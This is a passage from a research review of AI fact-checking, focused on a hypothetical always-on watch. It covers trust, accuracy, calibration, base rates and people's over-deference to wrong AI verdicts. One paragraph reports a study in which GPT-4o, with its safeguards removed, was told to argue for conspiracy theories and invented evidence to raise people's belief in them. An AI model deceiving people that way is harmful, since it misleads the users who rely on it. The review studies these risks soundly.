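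People may react to an AI product's name and owner, which a generic label like "an AI tool" leaves out. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans on fact-checks by Grok and by Perplexity, an AI search engine. The fact-checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But when participants knew which AI had produced a fact-check, their reactions to Grok split along party lines, while their reactions to Perplexity did not. Outside the experiment, people who ask Grok for fact-checks on X are more likely to be Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats.

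Ownership is one possible reason. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, is a prominent ally of Trump and has called rival systems "woke". *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether such associations matter. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of this message also mentioned the possible political ties of OpenAI's Sam Altman and showed a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

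Most of the AI's effect survived a warning that explicitly attacked its neutrality. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and 22.1% of people abandoned the belief completely, compared with 34.4% without a warning. Warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more, which suggests that they were defending their side.

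A bot's political slant can also matter very little. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, each restricted to news outlets of its own side, with 705 Americans who used them on political headlines. Most people recognised the slant, but correct verdicts still lowered trust in false headlines by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, whether or not the bot shared the user's politics. The slant mattered mainly for true headlines that were unwelcome to the user's side, where a bot from the opposing side raised trust less than one that seemed moderate. Trust also shifted when the bots were wrong.

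The two experiments are compatible. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the AI was biased against them and then had it challenge their opinions about policy. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people could infer a bot's slant from a list of outlets, and the bots checked specific headlines, often citing fact-checking organisations. Most everyday claims are more like the headlines, and many have no political side at all. A fact-checking watch's reputation would probably matter most in an argument about immigration and hardly at all in one about nuts.

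### Who is the corrector at the table?

In all these experiments, participants knew who was correcting them, but in a conversation the source is less clear. In the example of the two sisters and their grandmother's medicine, if the sister who hears the mistake is wearing the watch, she is corrected by a device, and her opinion of its maker may affect whether she believes the correction.

Whether the speaker knows that a correction came from software depends on how her sister, who is wearing the device, phrases it. If the wearer says "I don't think it lowers blood pressure", the correction seems to come from a sister whose honesty the speaker knows well but who probably has little medical expertise. Guillory and Geraci's results suggest that this could work well, but the speaker would be trusting her sister for a verdict that came from software, without knowing that software was involved.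 If the wearer says "my watch says it doesn't", the speaker can also judge the watch, using anything she has heard about the company behind it.

The wearer may also have something to gain. A wearer who has bet a lunch on Taylor Swift's Mandarin could mention only the alerts that help, and a friend who suspected this would have good reason to discount even an accurate one. In Ecker and Antonio's terms, the watch may have expertise, but the person relaying its alerts has become untrustworthy. A screen that everyone could see would remove that suspicion.

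Sometimes the wearer made the mistake, and a private alert lets them correct it themselves. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) suggests this could protect their standing. In an experiment, about 100 people found a chatbot that corrected its own error more trustworthy and more expert than one corrected by an outside expert or a web page. People may judge a friend differently from a chatbot, so the result applies more directly to the watch, which should retract its own false alarms before the wearer finds out from somebody else.

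No one has tested these arrangements, or the effect of the makers' interests, in live conversation. But if a company sold supplements, for example, wearers would have reason to question its alerts about vitamins.

### Trust that the corrector has earned

Designers could use these findings to try to make alerts more persuasive, for example by having a friend deliver them or by matching the product to the customer's politics. Neither change would make the alerts more accurate. Conversely, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people less receptive to ChatGPT even though the model hadn't changed.

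When the wearer trusts the watch more, both its right and wrong alerts have more effect. Suppose seven of ten alerts are right and each alert lowers belief in the flagged claim by 10 points. The right alerts remove 70 points of false belief and the wrong ones remove 30 points of true belief, for a net gain of 40. If the wearer trusted the watch twice as much, each alert would lower belief by 20 points and the net gain would be 80. But if only four of ten alerts were right, the same increase in trust would raise the net loss from 20 points to 40.

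People don't always choose the more accurate checker either. When He and colleagues let participants pick a bot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The two were about equally good at spotting false headlines in some sessions, but the left-leaning bot correctly identified 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. These figures depend on which outlets the researchers let each bot search, so they don't show which side's politics are better. But they show that people who pick the checker they find most agreeable can end up with a less accurate one. Most liberals chose the more accurate bot, but most of them probably chose it for its politics too.

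Whether a person wrote a fact-check can matter more than its verdict. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that fact-checks written by people made readers better at telling true headlines from false ones, while those from an early language model did not, even though the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines.

Some features that earn trust could also improve accuracy. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes research by Cameron Martel and colleagues on juries of ordinary people who judge online content. Americans of both parties preferred experts to individual laypeople, but considered a jury at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large and politically balanced and its members had consulted one another. Martel also argues that fact-checking systems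 need transparency and continual audits, but sees little corporate will to pay for them. For a watch, an audit could simply be a published record of how often its alerts were right on each topic.

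## How often would its verdicts be right?

AI models with web search now judge clear-cut written claims correctly about 98% of the time. On disputed posts on X, an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker only 58% of the time, though the professionals agreed with one another only slightly more often. Neither figure shows how many of a watch's alerts would be right. Most of what people tell each other is presumably true, and the watch could wrongly flag any of it, so a watch that judged 94% of claims correctly could still be wrong in more than half of its alerts.

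### Clear claims and disputed ones

The 98% comes from a small test. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, 95 claims about subjects such as medicine, history and mathematics. Of these, 57 were true and 38 were false. The model judged 96.8% correctly from memory and 97.9%, or all but two, with web search. The test had too few true claims to show how often the model raises false alarms. A system that wrongly flagged 5% of true claims would flag about three of the 57, and one that wrongly flagged 1% would usually flag one or none, so chance could easily hide the difference.

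Claims that people argue about are harder to check. Renault and colleagues also compared Grok and Perplexity with professional fact-checkers, using posts that people had asked the bots about in 2025. In the September 2026 version of their paper, according to Wack and Warren, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The bots did worse in an earlier version based on 100 posts, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 57.7% for Perplexity, against 64.0% among the professionals. Even in that version, the Grok models that developers can build into their own software came close to the professionals' level.

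A score of 57.9% therefore doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about 42% of the posts. If one professional calls a post misleading and another calls it accurate, Grok can match only one of them, and no scoring method can show which one it should have matched. For such posts, scoring Grok's verdict as correct means little more than that it agreed with one particular expert.

Some of this disagreement is about labels. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked five leading models with web search to judge 997 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, the fact-checking company that Jordanov runs. Each model had to choose "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" or "false". All five chose the same label for 37% of the claims, their answers were one step apart on 40%, and they were two or more steps apart on 23%. On 34 claims, one model answered "true" and another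 "false". All five agreed about half the time when most chose "true" or "false", but only 5% to 11% of the time when most chose one of the three labels in between.

The claims had no verified answers, so the test measures disagreement rather than error, although at least one model must be wrong when two give opposite verdicts. The models disagreed most on health claims, giving answers two or more steps apart on 30% of them. That is a bad sign for Fact-Nudger, since health is one of the topics it vibrates for.

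Scores also fall when a test uses graded labels. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, which rates claims on a scale of truthfulness. Working from memory, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on F1 averaged over the labels, where 1 is perfect. Reasoning and built-in web search helped little, while carefully chosen evidence helped much more. A watch has an easier task because it doesn't need to separate "mostly false" from "false", but it does need good evidence, which favours a closed library like ClaimGate's.

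### Recent claims and live use

News is difficult in another way, since there may be little evidence about it in the first few hours. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested RealTiCheck, a system that gathers evidence from the web and decides whether it supports a claim. They hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with the system's. When RealTiCheck required strong agreement among its sources (a threshold of 75%), the professionals agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance between missed claims and wrong ones, with an F1 of 0.83. On claims where the professionals were unanimous, F1 was 0.87.

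These figures describe confirmations, so they are closer to the quiet "supported" mark discussed earlier than to an alert that something is false. At the strict setting, about one mark in eight would have gone to a claim that the professionals did not consider supported. On existing test sets, limiting the evidence to relevant pages from mainstream news improved the system's score by 19.1%.

X has let AI systems write Community Notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such system from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher than the human ones. This advantage was smaller among raters further to the left or right, and it shrank faster on the right. Raters more often described the AI notes as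 neutral and well sourced.

X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute much of the gap to timing, because AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When they counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

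Raters can find a mistaken note helpful, so a helpful rating doesn't show that a note is accurate. The system also had two safeguards that a watch would lack. Users had already flagged each post as possibly misleading, and human raters decided which notes the public saw. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) calls human contributors the "ultimate authority" over what X displays.

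Without that review, mistakes reach users directly. On 28 August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published an audit in which several chatbots gave false answers about AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes. They did so both before and after Full Fact published its own fact-checks, so a chatbot can get an answer wrong even when the right one is online. The audit doesn't measure how often these errors happen, because Full Fact asked about fakes and false claims that were already causing trouble.

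According to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), Grok made two kinds of mistake about a Glasgow fire in March 2026. It accepted a false caption that placed footage of the fire in Tel Aviv, and it labelled a real photo of the fire as AI-generated. For a detector of false content, the first mistake is a false negative and the second is a false positive.

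Chatbots have done better on other questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, according to NPR's headline. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a longer test, in which staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, and many answers were reliable. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and a few chatbots changed their answers from one day to the next. An always-on fact-checker that did the same might flag a claim one day and not the next.

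The most impressive recent account is also the least similar to always-on checking of conversation. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes leaving an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out many steps by itself, to check 82 photos from X overnight in November. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition was not released until June 2005. Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, calls many of the results brilliant, but he gives no error rate and says the work "requires human validation".

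Caulfield's agent had all night to work, and Grok typically takes about a minute to answer a request on X, but a watch has only a few seconds to give an alert before the subject changes. An agent like Caulfield's could prepare the summary after a conversation, but its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate the alerts would be.

### How far to trust a stated confidence

A fact-checker that is sometimes wrong would be easier to tolerate if its confidence showed when to doubt it. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated system gives 75% confidence to 100 verdicts, about 75 of them will be correct. The table shows 100 verdicts from an invented, overconfident system.

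| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The gaps between the first column and the last are 15, 5 and 5 points. Researchers usually average them, giving more weight to rows with more verdicts, and call the result the expected calibration error, which is 11 points here. The row with the 15-point gap matters most, because a watch that spoke only at 95% confidence would be wrong one time in five.

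On Yang's clear-cut claims, GPT-5.4 with web search had a calibration error of about one point, since it was nearly always confident and nearly always right. Yang focused on a version that could also answer "uncertain". It did so for six of the 95 claims, three true and three false, and was right about 97.8% of the rest. The version that had to judge every claim was right 97.9% of the time, so it must have been right about at least four of those six. Allowing "uncertain" didn't improve accuracy on claims this easy, though it may on harder ones.

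Confidence is less informative outside such tests. The five models that Jordanov and colleagues tested rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, even though they often disagreed. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) calls this saturation, meaning that the reported numbers bunch together until they carry no information. A watch cannot use confidence to decide when to speak if nearly every verdict gets a 9.

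Researchers have tried to find better signals than the confidence a model reports. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning. The combined measure was better calibrated than stated confidence on three sets of fact-checking claims. Using it to decide how much searching each claim needed improved performance on false claims, usually the hardest kind to verify, by up to 15.2%.

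Wording alerts to sound uncertain is less promising. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether people could spot mistakes more easily when a model's least confident answers sounded uncertain. It found that this helped little because language models "often do not know when they are wrong". Starting an alert with "Possibly false" would help only if the system used that wording for the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

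Several models together can do better than one. Jordanov and colleagues grouped claims by the lowest confidence any of the five models gave. The models' verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of the 451 claims where every model gave at least 9, compared with 54% of the 149 claims where at least one model gave 6 or less. A watch could therefore stay silent unless several models were confident and agreed. This would cost more and take longer, and it wouldn't catch every mistake, because all five models can be confidently wrong if they find the same inaccurate web page.

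### Why truthful conversation produces false alarms

Suppose a watch checks 200 claims, of which 10 are false. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags eight of the false claims. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 5% of the 190 true ones, or 9.5 on average. The wearer gets 17.5 alerts, and eight of them are right, so the watch's precision (the share of alerts that are right) is 46%. If each alert weakens belief in a claim by the same amount, as in the calculation at the end of the previous section, this watch removes slightly more true belief than false.

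The general formula uses the base rate, the share of checked claims that are false:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The next table applies it to 200 claims with a sensitivity of 80% throughout.

| False claims among the 200 | Correct flags | False flags at 95% specificity | Precision at 95% specificity | Precision at 99% specificity |
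|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% | 45% |
| 10 (5%) | 8 | 9.5 | 46% | 81% |
| 50 (25%) | 40 | 7.5 | 84% | 96% |
| 100 (50%) | 80 | 5 | 94% | 99% |

The 5% is illustrative. The real share of false claims surely varies between a family dinner, a sales pitch and an argument about politics, and the first two rows show how much the results depend on it. If only 1% of claims were false, even a watch with 99% specificity would be wrong in more than half of its alerts.

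On-request checking belongs further down the table, because people ask about claims they already doubt. Wack and Warren examined requests that X users sent to Grok in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true, so the base rate of false claims was about 49%. That figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, so Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample. Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's judgements as the reference changed the share of true posts only slightly, to 50.2%.

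The claims submitted to Lenz give a lower estimate. At least three of the five models in Jordanov and colleagues' test agreed on 885 claims, and the majority verdict was "false" or "mostly false" for 224 of them, or 25%. The models could be wrong together, and Lenz's users are not typical, but both estimates are well above any plausible figure for ordinary conversation. The same software, judging claims equally well, could therefore be right in 84% to 94% of its flags when people ask it to check a claim, and in fewer than half when it listens all day.

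This makes a device look better in the laboratory than it would in use. Half the claims in the Fact-Nudger experiment's videos were false, as were 40% of those in Yang's test. Overall accuracy can mislead even more. In the 5% row, a watch with 95% specificity classifies 188.5 of the 200 claims correctly, or 94%. A watch that never gave an alert would classify the 190 true claims correctly, for an accuracy of 95%.

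If the watch caught all 10 false claims but still flagged 9.5 true ones, precision would rise only from 46% to 51%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead would increase precision to 81%. The most useful improvement a developer can make to an always-on system is therefore to reduce how often it contradicts true statements, and that rate is the most useful number to publish.

The filter that selects claims for checking can also improve precision by raising the base rate of false claims among those checked. Suppose a filter passes on nine of the 10 false claims but only 38 of the 190 true ones. The checker now receives 47 claims, 19% of them false. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, it gives 7.2 correct flags and 1.9 false ones, a precision of 79%, though a few more false claims are missed. This works only if the filter can recognise doubtful claims and not just checkable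 ones. It will also tend to pass on true claims that sound false, such as the claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn.

### Errors that speech adds

These calculations assume that the system has identified the claim correctly, which the tests mostly ensured. Lenz, for example, rewrites each submitted claim to remove ambiguous or emotional language before a model sees it. A watch has to find the claim in a transcript, which may contain mishearings like ClaimGate's.

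Chatbots may perform badly on garbled transcripts of speech. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) summarises an audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news, which found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts". The audit did not use speech transcripts, but a garbled transcript is much the same kind of imperfect prompt.

Even rare mishearing would lower the watch's precision. In the example with 99% specificity and 10 false claims out of 200, speech recognition might turn 2% of the true claims into false statements, perhaps by losing a "not". The watch would flag about three of the roughly four garbled claims, and its precision would fall from 81% to 62%, even though it had correctly judged the words it received.

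Even with a perfect transcript, an alert about a joke can be useless. Researchers struggle to separate jokes from serious messages even in writing. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classed 17.8% of 169,137 messages that people sent to Grok in spring 2025 as requests to verify something and 9.9% as humour. Two research assistants who labelled a sample by hand agreed only moderately on people's intentions (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

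Wack and Warren looked only at messages that asked Grok whether something was true or correct. An AI model classed 24.4% of these as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Renault and colleagues excluded about 5% of answers in their own data as humorous. These shares count different things, but the fivefold difference suggests that real questions are hard to tell from rhetorical or joking ones. In speech, tone of voice often makes a joke obvious, but a transcript doesn't record it.

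Hyperbole can mislead evaluators as well as software. Someone who says "I've been waiting a hundred years for this bus" says something false but deceives nobody. An alert from a watch would be annoying, yet a test that scored only literal truth would count it as correct. Measured precision could therefore be higher than the share of alerts a wearer would want.

Opinions shouldn't get a verdict, but chatbots seldom withhold one. Of the 24,439 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that Grok answered, it declined to judge only 2.1% and gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0%. Most of those posts contained factual claims, so the figures don't measure how Grok treats opinions. But a watch would pick up remarks like "that's the best restaurant in town" far more often than people ask Grok about them, so it needs a filter to ignore them.

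Missing context is probably the hardest of these errors to fix. Full Fact found that several chatbots gave a single answer to questions whose answers differ between the four UK nations. For example, "prescriptions are free" is true for everyone in Scotland but not for everyone in England, and two people talking in Edinburgh have no reason to mention where they are. The software might use the phone's location, but the speakers could be discussing a cousin in England.

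A remark can also be true and still mislead. Wack and Warren looked at posts that Grok had judged true but that carried a displayed Community Note calling them misleading. In 37.4% of those cases, the note disputed things like framing, missing context or outdated details, not the central claim. A watch that judged only the central claim would have marked those posts "supported".

Much everyday talk is about private matters that the web has no evidence on, such as who is coming to dinner or when a friend's party starts. The right response is to give no verdict, which ClaimGate records as "not covered". A system that searches the whole web could instead find another party with a similar name and tell the wearer that the friend has the time wrong.

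## Do people defer to the AI when it is wrong?

People often defer to the AI when it is wrong. In the experiment closest to an always-on fact-checker, a false alarm lowered people's belief in a true claim at least as much as a correct alert lowered their belief in a false one. Researchers have seen the same tendency with headlines, written explanations and image labels. Deferring isn't always a mistake, because the AI may be right more often than the person. People also reject plenty of good advice. Several remedies reduce over-deference in the laboratory, but most need more time than a conversation allows.

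### The watch experiment

Gupta and colleagues showed each of their 34 participants two sets of eight short clips on a laptop, one set with the Fact-Nudger watch and one without. Each clip made a claim about an everyday topic, such as that manatees control their buoyancy by farting (true) or that Canada has more lakes than the rest of the world combined (false). Participants could pause, rewind or search the web. They rated every claim from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) before and after the clips.

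The researchers scripted the alerts, deliberately making some wrong and leaving others out, and no AI was involved. They told participants that the watch had an AI system but said nothing about its accuracy.

Belief in the false claims started at 3.61 and fell to 2.38 with the watch but rose to 3.92 without it. Belief in the true claims rose to about 5 with or without the watch. Truth discernment, the gap between the two, was about 2.6 points with the watch and 1.1 without. The fall of 1.23 points equals about 20 points on a 100-point scale, more than the 0 to 15 expected from earlier experiments for a familiar falsehood. One likely reason is that participants gave their second rating minutes after the watch had shown them the answer.

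Belief in a false claim fell by almost three points among people who had heard it before, but only slightly among people who hadn't. Earlier research on corrections suggests the opposite. People who already knew a claim may have believed it more to begin with, so their belief had further to fall, while people new to it may have doubted from the start that an electric car could run without charging.

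The 34 participants each saw eight clips with the watch, or 272 viewings in all. The watch flagged a true claim in 31 viewings and missed a false one in 14. Gupta and colleagues report an accuracy of 87.5%, but these counts give 83%.

Belief in the wrongly flagged true claims fell by about one point, while belief in the other true claims rose by about 1.5. A statistical model also accounted for how much people cared about a topic, how open-minded they were and whether they had heard the claim before. In that model, a false alarm lowered belief by 2.34 points compared with true claims that got no alert, and a correct alert lowered it by 1.62 points compared with false claims that the watch missed. The difference between the two effects could be chance, but there is no sign that people resisted the wrong alerts more than the right ones.

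One of the false alarms probably concerned a report that the actor Robert Downey Jr. had signed a contract to return to Marvel's films. The published list of claims marks the report as true, next to an explanation that he did not sign. Few viewers could have known whether he had signed.

When the watch missed a false claim, participants' belief in it stayed about the same. There was no clear sign that missing alerts made false claims more believable (an implied truth effect), but 14 observations are too few to rule that out. One participant with a background in physics noticed that the watch had stayed still during a claim about a car powered by radio waves, and began to wonder about the system.

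Participants' trust in AI beforehand was moderate, at 3.97 out of 7, but a few said in interviews that they had come to defer to the watch entirely. One waited for the "lie detector" to buzz before moving on to the next clip. Another said that if the watch buzzed against a strongly held belief, they would be annoyed enough to look it up and prove the watch wrong. Checking actions rose from 5.3 to 10.5 per person, but that count included glances at the watch. Total viewing time didn't increase, so participants may mostly have been reading the alerts rather than looking for independent evidence.

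### How far the result carries

The experiment used clips instead of live conversation, so participants had no speaker in the room to offend. They could pause the clips, and they knew from the instructions that some of the statements were false. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory setting probably made people check more than they would in daily life. They also avoided political topics and didn't test belief again later.

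The error results rest on very few claims. Only 17 people saw each clip with the watch, so the 14 missed alerts could all come from one clip and the 31 false alarms from two. Participants might have resisted the false alarms more if the study had used different true claims, especially ones they knew something about.

The main comparison also treats 119 ratings (17 people for each of seven false claims) as independent, although each person gave several. One person's answers tend to be similar, which can make a result look more certain than it is. This is probably a minor problem here, because the statistical models account for differences between participants, and the estimated differences are very small. But the models don't account for differences between claims, so it is uncertain whether the effects would be as large with 16 other clips.

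The experiment is good evidence that people follow alerts about unfamiliar facts, whether the alerts are right or wrong, for at least a few minutes. It is much weaker evidence about what a listener does when the watch contradicts a friend.

### Verdicts, explanations and labels

The largest early experiment on AI fact-checks is now mostly of historical interest because it used ChatGPT 3.5. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2,159 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT called four of the 20 true headlines false and was unsure about another 13. Its verdicts didn't help readers tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones by 18 percentage points.

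Newer models give much better fact-checks, but the experiment's other findings are about how readers respond, so they may be less out of date. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by about 13 percentage points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief in the headline rose by about nine points. A watch that marks a false claim "not settled" might therefore lead more people to believe it.

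Explanations can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims that were based on Wikipedia and written to fool readers. People without help judged 59% of the claims correctly, compared with 74% for those who read a short ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict and 73% for those who read Wikipedia passages instead.

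People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 87% of the claims correctly when the explanation was right, but only 35% when it was wrong. That is worse than guessing, and worse than the 49% that people got right on the same claims without help. Readers spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Some said that the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, and others said that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. A correction works better when it gives a reason, but this experiment suggests that giving a reason also makes a false alarm more convincing.

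People can also take a label to mean more than it does. A claim posted with an image labeled "AI-Generated" can be true or false, because the label describes only how the image was made. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues tested such labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025. Each person judged 24 social media posts that paired a true or false claim with a photograph or an AI-generated image.

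Labelling AI images helped people reject false claims shown with those images, but it made them believe fewer of the true claims shown with them. People also believed more false claims illustrated with ordinary, unlabelled photographs. In one group, a third of the posts had the wrong label or lacked one they should have had, yet people still used the labels to judge whether claims were true. The effects were small, and overall the labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

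People were also poor at noticing the labelling mistakes. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, although the question may have prompted that answer. People wearing a fact-checking watch may be no better at judging how often it is wrong.

An alert about one detail could similarly cast doubt on everything else a speaker said. If a friend correctly warns that two medicines are dangerous together but gets the year of the discovery wrong, an alert about the year may lead the wearer to dismiss the warning too.

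### When the AI is good company

Some fact-checkers will speak aloud or answer follow-up questions, which may make people more likely to believe their mistakes. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. One of its answers was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

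A small icon warning that the answer might be wrong didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half of people clicked it when they had the choice, and some of them may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Checking a chatbot's answers doesn't always help. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of warm and less warm chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but participants still deferred to the chatbots too much. Some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

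An AI can also argue people into a false belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and instructions to argue for conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories rose by 13.6 points on average, about as much as it falls when an AI argues against them. Debunking had an advantage only in producing very large changes. Belief fell by 40 points or more in 16% of conversations debunking the theories, and rose by that much in 7% of conversations promoting them.

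That model was instructed to mislead and made up its evidence, which an honest fact-checker wouldn't do. But a wearer who discusses a mistaken alert with the AI could still become more convinced that the alert is right. One advantage of a line of text on a watch may be that it's too short to win the wearer over.

### When deferring is sensible

Over-deference means accepting a verdict when one's own judgement or the available evidence would have been a better guide. Believing a wrong answer can be reasonable, as when a traveller trusts the official timetable on a day when it is wrong.

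By this standard, most participants in the watch experiment behaved reasonably. Before the clips, they rated true claims only slightly higher than false ones, so they had little knowledge to rely on, and 105 of the watch's 136 alerts (77%) were correct. In ordinary talk, where most claims are true, fewer than half of the alerts may be right, and trusting them would then do harm. In the previous section's example, a watch gave eight correct alerts and 9.5 false ones. If each alert had the effect that Gupta and colleagues measured, the watch would remove about 13 points of false belief and 22 points of true belief.

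People who already have an opinion often keep it when the AI disagrees. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining human and AI judgements in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. The person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, with the AI right in 21 and the person right in 13. After seeing the AI's answer, people switched to it in only 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of those where it was wrong.

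| What the person does after a disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Decides after seeing the AI's answer, as people did | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 21 | 0 | 21 |

These people would have done better by deferring more, and so would the participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, but its readers were right about 74% because they couldn't tell when to disagree with it.

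A single mistake can also put people off using an AI checker. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how 22 people checked articles that used data, one participant stopped using the automatic checker for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict. That wasn't unreasonable, since the checker was excellent on sound claims but recognised only 12 of 29 misleading ones, while participants recognised 15.

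These results suggest that wearers will defer too much on subjects they know nothing about and too little on subjects where they already have a view. They would probably believe a false alarm about an actor's contract but reject one about their own job, which might make them distrust later alerts that are correct.

Regular help from an AI may also weaken the judgement people need to catch its mistakes. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real and discussing them with an AI. They did 21% better with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. Fatigue may explain some of the decline, and a watch that buzzes a few times a day offers much less help than a discussion of every item. But a wearer who stops questioning whether claims are true still gets less practice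 at judging them.

### Showing the evidence

The most promising change to an alert is to show evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind paid people to judge whether sentences written by AI were accurate. The AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the average person 75.1%. But people did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers tested different ways of helping people judge those.

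When the checker's verdict was right, showing people its search results and quotations from web pages raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw this evidence did no worse than those without help (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right but lowered it significantly when the verdict was wrong, cancelling the benefit. After participants had gained experience, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the verdict and the checker's confidence, made them less accurate.

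In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants evidence alongside the AI's verdict, not in place of it. Participants accepted the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Nearly two-thirds opened both pieces of evidence for every claim. Warren and colleagues report that only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that offered links to outside pages. So the evidence needs to be on the same screen as the verdict.

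Conversation rarely leaves time to check the evidence for a claim. Warren and colleagues allowed five minutes per claim, and people in Si and colleagues' experiment needed two and a half minutes to judge a claim from Wikipedia passages. A watch could show one short quotation with its source, such as a line from a food regulator about nuts in chocolate bars, but nobody has tested whether that is enough.

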